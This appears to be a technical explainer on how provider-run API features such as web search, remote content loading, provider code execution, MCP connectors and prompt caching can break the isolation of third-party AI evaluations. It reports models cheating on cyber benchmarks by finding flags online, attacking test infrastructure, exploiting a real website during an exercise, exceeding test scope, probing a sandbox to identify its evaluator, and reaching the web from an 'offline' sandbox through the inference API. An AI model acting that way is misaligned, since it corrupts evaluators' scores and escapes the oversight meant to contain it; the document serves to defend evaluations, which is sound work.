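# Provider-run features in model APIs and the isolation of third-party AI evaluations

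## How an outside evaluation is set up and what isolation is meant to ensure

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that developed it. Some of these tests measure ordinary skills such as programming. Others, known as dangerous-capability tests, measure whether a model can help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and evaluators often run them in an environment with no internet connection. The model itself usually runs on the servers of a provider (often, but not always, the developer), and the evaluator reaches it over an inference API, the interface that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The provider's servers have internet access, and several providers' servers can search the web, load files or run code while answering a request. An evaluator can therefore disconnect all its own machines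 from the internet and still leave the model under test with a way to reach the web.

When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a research organisation) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI provided API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also supplied written answers to a questionnaire and a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which is the software that gives the model its task, passes on its tool calls and records the run. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. By this account, all of METR's direct contact with the model went through the API.

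### The parts, and one step of a run

The evaluator supplies the rest of the setup. One widely used harness is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released as open source in May 2024. AISI reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave up its internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and that METR built its own platform on Inspect. The public documentation for METR's platform, Hawk, describes the usual division of labour in some detail.

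METR's *Architecture* describes a setup in which a runner controls the evaluation and calls the model. The model's commands run separately in a sandbox, which consists of one or more containers with restricted access to everything around them. Requests to the inference API pass through a model proxy, a server that the evaluator operates between the runner and the providers. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* explains that Hawk's proxy authenticates each request, checks whether the user may call the requested model, and routes the request to the right provider.

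*Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect documentation, gives a small task that illustrates one complete step. The model must find out whether a file called "bar.txt" exists in the current directory, and its only tool lists files.

1. The runner sends a request to the proxy. It contains the question and a description of the tool. The proxy checks the runner's credentials and forwards the request to the provider.
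2. The provider's servers run the model. The model cannot see the directory, so its answer is a tool call: a structured piece of text with the name of the tool and the directory to list.
3. The runner receives the tool call and executes the tool's code in its own process. That code sends a single command into the sandbox, and the sandbox returns the list of files.
4. The runner adds the list to the conversation and sends a new request. The model now has what it needs and answers "Yes", which the harness compares with the correct answer.

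A longer task repeats the middle of this loop, perhaps hundreds of times. The model produces text on the provider's machines, and the runner controls what happens with that text, so the model never interacts with the sandbox directly. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security feature, because Inspect has to initiate every command from outside the sandbox.

In the third step, a tool's code still runs in the main evaluation process even when the task has a sandbox. Only the work that the code explicitly sends to the sandbox container runs there.

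### Three routes to the outside world

In this arrangement, traffic can reach the internet from the sandbox's own network, from the harness, or from the provider's servers.

When evaluators call a test offline, they are usually referring to the sandbox's network. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers of the same test, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration also switches the network off, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. An evaluator who writes a custom configuration and omits the one line that disables the network therefore gives the sandbox internet access.

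The harness needs its own network connections. Hawk leaves the runner's outbound traffic open because the runner has to reach the proxy and install software packages. METR treats the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, so it keeps API keys and the proxy's address out of the sandbox. But trusted code, such as a custom tool or scoring script that runs in the evaluation process, can access the internet whatever the container's settings are.

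The remaining route to the network is through the provider's servers. AISI's documentation states that switching off the container's network "does not restrict network access from the evaluation process or model provider".

| Route | Where the traffic starts | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox's network | Commands that the model runs in the container | The container's and the cluster's network rules |
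| The harness's connections | The runner: tool code, scoring scripts, package installation, calls to the proxy | The runner's network rules and the evaluator's choice of tools |
| The provider's servers | The provider's infrastructure, while it answers a request | The content of the request and the provider's own settings |

A firewall around the sandbox has no effect on the provider's servers because it inspects only the traffic that crosses it. When a provider's server carries out a web search, the query and results travel between the provider's data centre and the search index without crossing the evaluator's network. That network carries only the request to the inference API and the answer, over a connection that must stay open for the test to run. An address-based firewall cannot tell which requests set off a web search, because they differ from other requests only in their content,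 which a proxy can read.

METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the sandbox's network rules do not govern tools that run on a provider's infrastructure. It says an evaluator should therefore treat enabling one "as granting network access" and leave such tools off in a high-risk evaluation, unless the evaluation is about them. Limiting the sandbox to a short list of permitted websites does not help, since the provider's servers can reach the whole internet.

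The route may also change even when the task does not. AISI's *Standard Tools* lists two ways for a model to run Python in Inspect. One always uses the evaluator's sandbox. The other uses the provider's code-execution service if there is one and, by default, falls back on the sandbox if there isn't. Two models given the same task file can therefore have their code run in different places, under different network rules. Web search in Inspect also varies by model. For some models the provider runs the search, and for others the harness calls an outside search company. An evaluator comparing models would need to check where each tool ran before treating the conditions as equal.

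### What isolation is supposed to protect

Evaluators isolate tests for three reasons, and a given leak may matter for one of them and hardly at all for another.

Isolation is meant to keep scores valid, because a test no longer measures skill if the model can look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, has published examples from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reviewed transcripts of models working on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the flag or a walkthrough online three times, and o3 did so once. The other models in the comparison, including several from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had no such cases. These numbers are small, but the effect can be larger elsewhere. NIST also cites work by Scale AI, which caught models searching for benchmark answers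 and found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

Newer models still cheat. In AISI's 2026 study of cybersecurity tests, The Decoder reports, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. Those rates include guessing and attacks on the test infrastructure as well as online searches. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so evaluators cannot assume that the problem will shrink or grow with the next release.

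One purpose of isolation is to keep a model that is practising an attack from reaching real systems. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. The exercises were meant to be offline, and the models had been told that they were, but a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model exploited the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI stresses that the incident involved no sophisticated escape.

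Isolation cannot do this job alone in tests that need the internet. OpenAI's account also describes an AISI exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could fetch their own tools, as a human attacker would. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions named the permitted targets but did not say how the agents could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this omission may have contributed. The run started on 25 July, and AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July. In both incidents, the opening that OpenAI describes was in the evaluator's own environment, not in a provider-run tool. The incidents are evidence of what can happen when a test has an unintended or loosely bounded connection, but they are not much evidence of how often the provider's side is the cause.

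Isolation is meant to keep test questions confidential, because they lose their value once they circulate. When AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can break out of containers, it published only scenarios based on known classes of vulnerability and kept a private test set for its own use, for reasons of security and "evaluation integrity". A model that pastes a private question into a search query gives the search provider a copy. Limiting a sandbox to read-only web requests does not prevent this because, as METR points out, the limit restricts a request's method but not the contents of its address or headers.

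Reference solutions and hidden tests also have to be kept secret from the model. METR recommends putting them in a container with no network at all, so that the agent cannot reach them from its own container. Sandbox isolation cannot keep the questions from the provider, because every request contains them. For that, the evaluator depends on a storage agreement such as zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not keep requests and answers after serving them.

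### AISI's three axes, and where the provider's tools fall

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model may use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents a model from escaping to or compromising the machine running the sandbox. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet. The protocol is meant to let evaluators choose a suitable strength on each axis for each evaluation, so AISI's plugins range from Docker containers to full virtual machines for high-risk work.

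Provider-run tools do not fit neatly into this scheme. A provider's web search belongs on the network axis in that it connects the model with external systems, but the evaluator controls it on the tooling axis, by not offering the tool. The evaluator's network settings have no effect on it. Code execution at the provider also falls outside the evaluator's host isolation, because the code runs on the provider's host, behind whatever barriers the provider has built. An evaluation can therefore have the strictest host and network settings and still give the model internet access through its tools. Hawk's configuration reflects this by keeping permission for provider-run tools separate from the list of websites that the sandbox may reach.

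Even a careful list of tools may omit some provider-run features, because not all of them are tools. For example, a request can contain a content reference, which is a web address or file ID that the provider uses to load material not included in the request. The model then receives outside content without a tool call.

It may be better to start with the claim a test has to support and then work out where the boundary should be. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as the whole bounded experiment around a system, not only the container that hosts it. Its model has eight components, including the system under test, the boundary, the monitoring and the residual risk, which is whatever still gets out across the boundary despite the controls. Under its weakest-link rule, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. For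 example, the statement "the model had no internet access" needs evidence about the sandbox, the harness and the provider, and good evidence about the sandbox does not make up for having none about the provider.

### When the agent runs inside the sandbox

In the setup described so far, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. The evaluator's code writes each request, including the list of tools, and the model can influence what happens only through the text it returns.

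Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, by contrast, are complete programs that compose their own requests to a model. Evaluators often want to test the model and program together, as customers use them. The program has to run inside the sandbox, where the files and commands are, so the sandbox needs a route to the inference API. Inspect provides one by redirecting the agent's API calls to a local proxy server, which passes them back to the harness, so the sandbox can stay closed to the rest of the internet.

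But the requests now originate in the untrusted environment. AISI warns that web search, web fetching, code execution and connections to remote tool servers all run at the model provider, and that an agent that names one of them in a request still reaches the network. A model that can run commands in the sandbox may be able to write such a request itself. When the proxy in METR's Hawk refuses a provider-run tool, the error message leaves out the name of the setting that would allow it, because the model under evaluation may have sent the request.

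The connection to the API can also reveal information. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. At first, its only outside connection was through internal proxies to model APIs. During the experiment, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred a staff member's full name. A single API call gave it a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and it used their names to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. It also worked out that it was being evaluated, which is a problem for the score too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. AISI thinks removing more detail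 may not solve this, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test.

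## Search, file retrieval and code execution on the provider's servers

While answering a request, a provider's server can search the web and load pages, open a file or web address that the request refers to, run code in its own container, or call a tool on another organisation's server. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect reported in *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* that a model in a supposedly offline sandbox had reached the web through the inference API. Inspect and other evaluation software have since been patched.

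Tools on other organisations' servers usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A remote connector is the provider feature that calls these "MCP servers" for the model. The table compares remote connectors with the other three kinds of feature.

| | Web search and page retrieval | Content references | Provider-hosted code execution | Remote connectors |
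|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The request lists the tool, and the model decides when to use it | Whoever writes the request; the model makes no tool call | The request lists the tool, or a newer web tool starts it | The request names the server, and the model decides when to call its tools |
| Which machine acts | The provider's, using a search index or the live web | The provider's | A container at the provider | The provider's, which contacts the remote server |
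| What the model receives | Search results or page text | The file or page, as part of its input | The output of its commands | Whatever the remote tool returns |
| What the evaluator sees | The call, page addresses and, for some tools, the text | The reference in the request | The commands and their output | The call and its result |
| On by default? | Off in most plain APIs, on in some agent products | The tool list has no switch for it | Off, unless a web tool starts it | Off, but naming a server enables all its tools |
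| Limits on offer | Domain lists, caps on the number of uses | The search tools' domain lists do not cover it | Anthropic's container has no internet access | Lists of permitted tools |

### Web search and page retrieval

In the main APIs of Anthropic and OpenAI, a caller turns on search by adding it to the list of tools in a request. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model writes a query, and the API runs the search and gives the model the results. This can repeat many times within one request. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. The harness does not run any of these searches, though the caller sees each call and its result in the response, as Anthropic's *Server tools* explains.

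With a reasoning model, OpenAI's search tool can also open pages and search for text in them, so a single entry in the tool list covers both search and retrieval. Anthropic offers page retrieval as a separate tool. Google calls its built-in search "grounding", and AISI lists it as available for Gemini 2.0 and later models. Gemini 2.x models cannot combine grounding with an evaluator's own tools, and Inspect raises an error if someone tries. This restriction incidentally kept Google's search out of any test that also gave the model one of the evaluator's tools, such as a shell in the sandbox. Gemini 3 and later models can combine them, so evaluators who unknowingly relied on the restriction no longer have it with those models.

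Defaults vary between products, even within one company. For example, OpenAI's *Web search* explains that asking for a search in the prompt does not turn on the search tool in the Agents API. Other products search without being asked.

| Product | Is search on if the caller does not list it? | How it behaves once it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Messages API | No | The caller can cap the number of searches |
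| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Yes, in the standard agent toolset | The cap is not available |
| OpenAI's Responses API | No | It uses the live web unless the caller chooses stored content |
| OpenAI's Chat Completions API with the search model | Yes | The model searches before every answer, and domain filters are not available |
| OpenAI's Agents API | No | It uses the live web unless the caller chooses stored content |

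An evaluator who moves a test from Anthropic's Messages API to Managed Agents may therefore add web access without changing the task. If an evaluator using AISI's Inspect software includes its search tool without naming an outside search company, Inspect by default enables the built-in search of every provider that has one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and Perplexity.

#### Live and stored search

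OpenAI's search tool lets callers restrict search to cached or indexed content. The older preview version, which OpenAI still accepts for existing software, ignores this setting and searches the live web. A caller using that version can therefore send a request for offline search that looks correct but still searches the live web.

The stored mode also provides only some of the benefits of isolation. It prevents the search tool from contacting outside sites, which matters if a test involves attacks, but it does much less to keep scores valid, because a stored copy of a benchmark contains the same answers as the live page.

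#### Domain lists

OpenAI accepts up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains in the Responses API, and its Agents API accepts up to 100 permitted ones. Anthropic accepts a list of either permitted or blocked domains, but not both in the same request. At both companies, listing a domain also covers its subdomains.

Evaluators can give Anthropic's web search and page retrieval tools lists of blocked or permitted sites. An entry for the search tool can name part of a site, such as a single blog. The retrieval tool matches only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. If an evaluator uses a path to block the one page with a benchmark's answers, the page stays out of search results, but the retrieval tool can still load it. The same mistake in a list of permitted sites doesn't weaken isolation, because the tool then won't load the page. A permitted list is also safer because nobody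 can list every site that holds a copy of a public benchmark.

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can load only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the output of the caller's own tools, or earlier searches and fetches. Anthropic introduced the rule to make it harder for a model to send confidential data to an outside site inside a made-up address, and it warns that some risk remains. The rule does much less to limit what the model can read, at least when search is also on, because every search adds new addresses to the conversation. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of fetches.

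#### What the search record shows

After a search, Anthropic returns the query and, for each result, the page's address, title and age. It also returns the text that Claude read, but encrypted, and the caller has to send this back unchanged if the conversation continues. Citations quote up to 150 characters. An evaluator can therefore see that a model found a page, but may have to visit the page to learn whether it held the answer, and the page may have changed by then. Page retrieval is easier to check because the response includes the full text.

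By default, the output of OpenAI's web search cites only the most relevant pages. A caller can request the full list of URLs the model consulted, which is often longer. An evaluator who keeps only the citations will miss pages that the model read but did not cite. OpenAI's record of a search usually, but not always, includes the queries.

Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context. An optional setting, meant for agent software that does not need the raw results, removes the records of these searches from the response once the code has finished. In an evaluation those records are evidence, so whoever controls the request should keep the default setting, which returns everything.

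### Search-time contamination

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far search can distort a benchmark, using only page addresses. In mid-2025, they gave three search agents from Perplexity the questions from three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that the agents went through four times.

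The Scale AI researchers ran the agents with default settings and the same prompts they gave models without search. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if a source's address belonged to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. The benchmarks' owners had restricted access to the original files of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but other users had uploaded open copies.

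About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated for each agent, compared with about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The study's headline figure of roughly 3% therefore fits Humanity's Last Exam best. In some logs, an agent noted that it had found the official answer and used it instead of its own calculation.

On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions, and another's was 20 points higher. Two agents answered every contaminated SimpleQA question correctly, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions. These comparisons are weak evidence on their own because the contaminated questions might have been easier.

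Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, the figure that NIST cites. This is a much better test because it compares an agent with itself on the same questions, and it also revealed an effect on GPQA that the first comparison had hidden. But the 15% applies only to the contaminated questions. If it is a drop in percentage points, it lowers the total score by about half a point when 3% of a benchmark is contaminated. That is small compared with the benefit of search itself, which roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. It can still matter for a ranking because, as the researchers point out, OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2%.

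Blocking one website probably did not remove all the contamination. When the researchers limited search to pages from before a benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search, so newer pages seem to have helped. Some of those pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions. However, the date filter relies on information that websites supply about themselves, so it can miss pages without that information.

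It is also unclear how far the 3% applies to the large developers' search tools. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspected that several of the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The result offers little reassurance about a test run today, because the detector looked only for Hugging Face addresses and search tools have changed a good deal since then.

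AISI's 2026 cheating rates do not show whether search-time contamination has become more or less common, because they do not count online searches separately.

### Content references

Removing search and page retrieval from the tool list disables only the features the model has to call. The provider's server can still load content referenced in the message alongside the question. For example, if the message contains an image's web address instead of the image itself, the server loads the image and adds it to the model's input without a tool call that the harness could refuse or record.

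Prime Intellect notes that inference APIs generally support this kind of remote loading, mostly for images and other media. The feature spares customers from uploading large files with every request.

The domain lists do not block this route. Anthropic and OpenAI both put them in the search tool's entry in the tool list, so they restrict only that tool and are absent from any request that omits it. An evaluator who wants to exclude outside content has to examine the messages as well as the tools.

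A reference can also be the ID of a previously uploaded file, which raises the separate problem of stored files outlasting a run. Such a reference can take effect with little or no action by the model. If a request to Anthropic's code-execution service includes files for the container, Anthropic loads them in advance and bills for the container's time even if the model never runs any code.

How serious this is depends on who writes the requests. In a simple question-and-answer test, the harness writes all of them, and the evaluator can check the dataset for web addresses beforehand. Even then, links are a weakness because the provider has to contact the sites that host the images, and an image may change or disappear between runs. If a coding agent writes its own requests, the evaluator has to check each one before it is sent, because checking the dataset is no longer enough.

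References in a model's answers can also cause the evaluator's own harness to make unwanted web requests. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for Inspect, which used to download images from any web address that a Mistral model included in its output. Since version 0.3.277, Inspect has recorded the address as text instead.

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own servers still face this issue, because the software that serves the model may also load remote content. Several widely used programs now disable remote loading by default or accept a list of permitted domains.

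### Two places where code can run

"Code execution" can mean running code in the evaluator's sandbox or in a container on the provider's servers. AISI lists provider-run Python execution for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok models. Anthropic's version also accepts shell commands and can create and edit files.

According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container has no internet access of its own and allows no outbound requests, so Claude can use only the packages already installed. The container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of storage. The response includes the commands and their output, which gives the evaluator a fairly full record.

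The evaluator's time limits and monitoring do not apply to code that runs on Anthropic's servers. If a test measures what a model can do with given resources, those servers add to the resources, and the evaluator has to decide whether to allow them.

Code execution on the provider's servers can also lower scores. Anthropic warns that when a request offers both the provider's container and a shell that the caller runs, Claude may confuse the two machines. It sometimes uses the wrong one or acts as if they shared files. If a model saves a script in Anthropic's container and then looks for it in the evaluator's sandbox, it won't find it, and the failure may look like a lack of skill. Anthropic recommends explaining the difference in the system prompt, but evaluators can do this only if they know that there are two machines.

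Versions of Anthropic's web search and retrieval tools from February 2026 onwards use code to filter what they find, and the API automatically starts a container for that code even if the request does not list code execution. On Claude 4.6 and later models, Inspect uses these versions unless the evaluator specifies an older one or runs the model on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex, two cloud services that host other companies' models. An evaluator who adds only web search to an Inspect task may therefore also give Claude a place to run code.

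A caller can prevent this by requiring Claude to call the search tool directly. The choice also affects confidentiality, because Anthropic's basic search and retrieval tools are eligible for zero data retention, while the versions that filter with code are eligible only if the caller turns the filtering off.

Some products run the entire agent on the provider's servers. InfoQ (2025) describes the web version of Claude Code, which copies a user's code repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The machine's internet access depends on the user's settings. A separate proxy handles communication with GitHub and checks, for example, that the agent sends changes only to the permitted branch. Anthropic thus runs both a container that never has internet access and a virtual machine that may have it. A reader told only that a model's code "ran in Anthropic's sandbox" could not tell which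 of the two was used.

### Remote connectors and the approval step

A request that uses Anthropic's connector must specify the remote server and which of its tools to enable. Anthropic's *MCP connector* explains that Anthropic's API then contacts the server directly, so the caller needs no connecting software. The server must be reachable over the public internet, so an evaluator cannot keep the connection within a closed test network, even if they own the server.

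Connectors involve a third party that may be outside the control of both the evaluator and the provider. The third party's remote server receives whatever the model puts into a tool call and can return anything. Anthropic reports each call, its inputs and its result in the response, but it does not offer zero data retention for connectors and keeps the data under its standard policy.

All of a server's tools are enabled by default. The caller can switch off individual tools, or switch everything off and permit tools by name. If the caller lists a tool that the server does not have, the API returns no error and Anthropic only logs a warning on its side. A caller who misspells the name of a tool they want to block will therefore leave it enabled without noticing. Permitting tools by name is safer because the caller will find that a tool whose name they misspelled does not work.

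Servers can also change their tools at any time, including during a conversation. In a September 2026 test version of the connector, Anthropic lets callers fix the list of tools in advance, so Claude receives the same names, descriptions and input formats throughout. This makes runs easier to compare, but the remote server can still change what it does when it receives a call.

#### Why Inspect refuses some connectors

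Evaluators can require approval for a model's tool calls. In Inspect, an approval policy sends chosen calls to a person or a program before Inspect runs them. In AISI's example, a model operates a desktop computer, and a person approves its mouse clicks and key presses while other actions go ahead automatically. This works because the harness can wait for a decision before acting on an ordinary tool call, and discard the call if it is rejected.

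A remote connector skips this step. The provider calls the remote tool while the model is still producing its answer, and the harness normally receives the call and the result together. By then, a reviewer can no longer stop the remote server from sending an email, changing a record or returning the solution.

Until October 2026, Inspect allowed this even when an evaluator had set an approval policy. Version 0.3.277, which UK AISI released on 6 October, rejects remote MCP servers while a policy is active. This is less convenient for evaluators, but it is better than a policy that appears to cover every tool and leaves some out without warning. An evaluator who needs both an MCP server and an approval policy can connect to the server from the harness instead. The approval step then applies to the server's tools as it does to any other tool the harness runs.

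UK AISI's entry covers only remote connectors, although provider-run search and code execution have the same weakness. Anthropic's API departs from the usual order only when Claude calls a provider-run tool and one of the caller's own tools together. The API then waits for the caller's results before running the provider-run tool, so the harness receives the provider-run call before it is executed and could stop there. But an evaluator cannot build an approval process on this, because the model's choice of tools determines when it happens.

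Approval can also fail when a policy applies to a tool by name, because a coding agent in the sandbox declares its own names for the tools it uses. Since version 0.3.287, released on 31 October, Inspect has checked the agent's calls under the name of the tool it will run, whatever name the agent uses.

### Coding agents and gateways with their own search

Evaluators who test a coding agent may get a search tool they didn't choose. Prime Intellect mentions OpenAI's Codex as a harness that comes with web search, and Claude Code has its own search tool. When Claude Code runs inside an Inspect sandbox, Inspect now uses the version of Anthropic's search tool that Claude Code declares, unless the evaluation sets another. An update to Claude Code could therefore change how search works in an evaluation whose files haven't changed.

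Claude Desktop shows how hard it can be to control such tools with a list of hosts that the agent may reach. Anthropic's guide to running the app with other inference providers describes such a list, but provider-run search is exempt from it. In ordinary chats, page retrieval runs on the user's device, and the app checks every address against the list, including redirects. In the app's Claude Code sessions, the list approves certain hosts in advance but doesn't block the rest, and in the default mode the agent can load a page from an unlisted host without asking the user. Shell commands follow the list only where Claude Code's own sandbox is running, and the sandbox doesn't run on Windows.

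A single list can thus have no effect on search, apply strictly to page retrieval in a chat, and apply only partly in a coding session. To remove search, an administrator has to disable the tool by name.

Requests may also pass through an API gateway, a service that accepts requests in one place and forwards them to several providers. Some gateways, including Anthropic's own gateway for its apps, pass search requests on unchanged. Claude Desktop cannot detect which provider is behind Anthropic's gateway. Other gateways, such as the open-source LiteLLM, can intercept a model's search request, run the search through a company that the gateway's operator has chosen, and return the results. Anthropic advises gateways that translate between API formats to present such results in the format of its own search tool, so an evaluator who reads the response may be unable to tell which company ran the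 search.

OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to models from many developers, has its own search tool. According to OpenRouter's *Web Search*, the tool works with any model on the service, and OpenRouter runs the searches. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out web access just because a model's developer offers no search.

The host also affects what a search can reach. Amazon Bedrock serves searches from its own index and cache by default, and AWS states that no request data leaves AWS for retrieval. OpenAI's API searches the live web by default. Both services accept a tool of the same name in the same place in the request, so two evaluators could send identical requests, one testing a model with live web access and the other testing it with Amazon's stored copy of the web.

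## Caches and stored state that link separate runs

Evaluators usually assume that nothing carries over from one run of a test to the next. This assumption can fail even when every search tool is off, because the provider's servers keep some material after a request has finished. This cached or stored material can include saved conversations, uploaded files, code containers, copies of web pages, and values the model computed while processing a prompt. The computed values mostly affect speed and cost, but a saved conversation, file or page can add new text to the model's input.

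### Prompt caching

A model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes intermediate results called key-value states. OpenAI explains that these let the model refer back to earlier tokens while it processes new input and writes its answer. Computing these states for a long prompt takes time, so providers save them and reuse them when another request begins with the same text.

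The match must be exact from the first token. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a provider that has cached "The quick brown fox jumps". The prompt "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the work on the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing because its first word differs. In OpenAI's API, according to *Prompt Caching 201*, caching applies only to prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, matches grow in steps of 128 tokens, and both requests have to reach the same machine. Tool definitions and images count as part of the prompt.

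Prompt caching therefore cannot give a model new information, since the provider uses the saved states only for text that the new request already contains. In the type of model behind virtually all chatbots, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so reuse should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Gu and colleagues did find a deviation in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. When the cache was in use, most of those numbers differed from their usual values by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The researchers suspect that OpenAI stored the states at lower numerical precision. In a chat model, such a difference could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer would then diverge. That would add noise to a score, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour correct answers.

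Lower costs from caching can affect a score if a test has a spending limit. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of writing to Claude Fable 5.2's five-minute cache as $10 per million tokens and the price of reading from it as $0.20. If two runs open with the same 100,000 tokens, those tokens cost $1.00 in the first run and $0.02 in the second, so the second has more money left for later steps. Limiting the number of steps instead of the spending avoids this problem.

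#### How long the states last

Anthropic keeps cached states for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts that period. The period begins when a request starts, so if an answer takes four minutes to arrive, the next request must start within about a minute to use the cache. Anthropic holds the states in memory, together with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and deletes both after they expire. Callers of the Messages API have to request caching, while in Managed Agents it is always on.

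Cache lifetimes have grown at other providers. When OpenAI launched prompt caching in 2024, it typically cleared the cache after five to ten minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of its last use. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, now keeps cached prompts for up to 24 hours by default on models newer than GPT-5.4, and does not offer the shorter in-memory option for them. METR's notes on cost tracking mention OpenAI cache writes of 30 minutes and 12 hours. An evaluator who spaces runs an hour apart can therefore no longer assume the cache will be empty.

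### Finding a cached prompt by its timing

Caching a prompt usually shortens the time to first token, which is the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives. Callers can measure this delay. If a long prompt that a caller has never sent before gets an unusually fast response, someone else may recently have sent a prompt with the same beginning. This matters most when unrelated customers share a cache.

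In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues used this effect to audit 17 commercial providers. They collected response times in two ways:

1. For a cache miss, they sent a new prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. The chance of two such prompts sharing even their first 15 tokens is negligible.
2. For a likely cache hit, one user sent a random prompt up to 25 times. A second user then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.

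The researchers limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token. Each test compared 250 response times from each procedure, collected in random order. Without caching, the two sets of times should have the same distribution. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and reported caching only if a gap that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching. They began with a single user, then moved to two users in the same organisation, then to users in different organisations, stopping when they no longer found caching.

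They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared the cache of at least one model. For OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only users in the same organisation shared cached prompts, as the two companies had documented.

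The strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the audit could miss caching. For example, DeepSeek reported cache hits in its API responses, but its response times showed no difference. The count of eight is therefore best read as a minimum. The researchers' ability to tell hits from misses by timing also fell towards chance for prompts well below 1,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues could not use timing to recover a prompt they did not already have, because they would have had to guess it one token at a time and could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. Each guess also entered the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement. The demonstrated risk to an evaluator with private test questions is therefore fairly narrow, in that someone who already has a question could learn that another customer has recently used it.

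### What providers have changed, and the problem of shared credentials

The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* now states that only members of the same organisation can access a shared cache. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, an unofficial guide, lists Claude's cache as separate for each workspace (a subdivision of an account) on Anthropic's API, and for each organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex. Google Cloud will disable Claude's prompt caching for a project if the customer asks support.

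These boundaries depend on the provider knowing which customer sent a request. A gateway such as OpenRouter can hide this by forwarding all its users' requests under its own credentials. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested for cache sharing between accounts in November and December 2025, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey found no sharing when requests went directly to the providers, but found it at all three when requests went through OpenRouter's default setup.

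| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter users |
|---|---|
| Groq | Its own token counts showed cache hits in 100% of the tests |
| Fireworks | Response times differed far beyond what chance would explain |
| OpenAI | Its own token counts showed cache hits in 4.8% of the tests |

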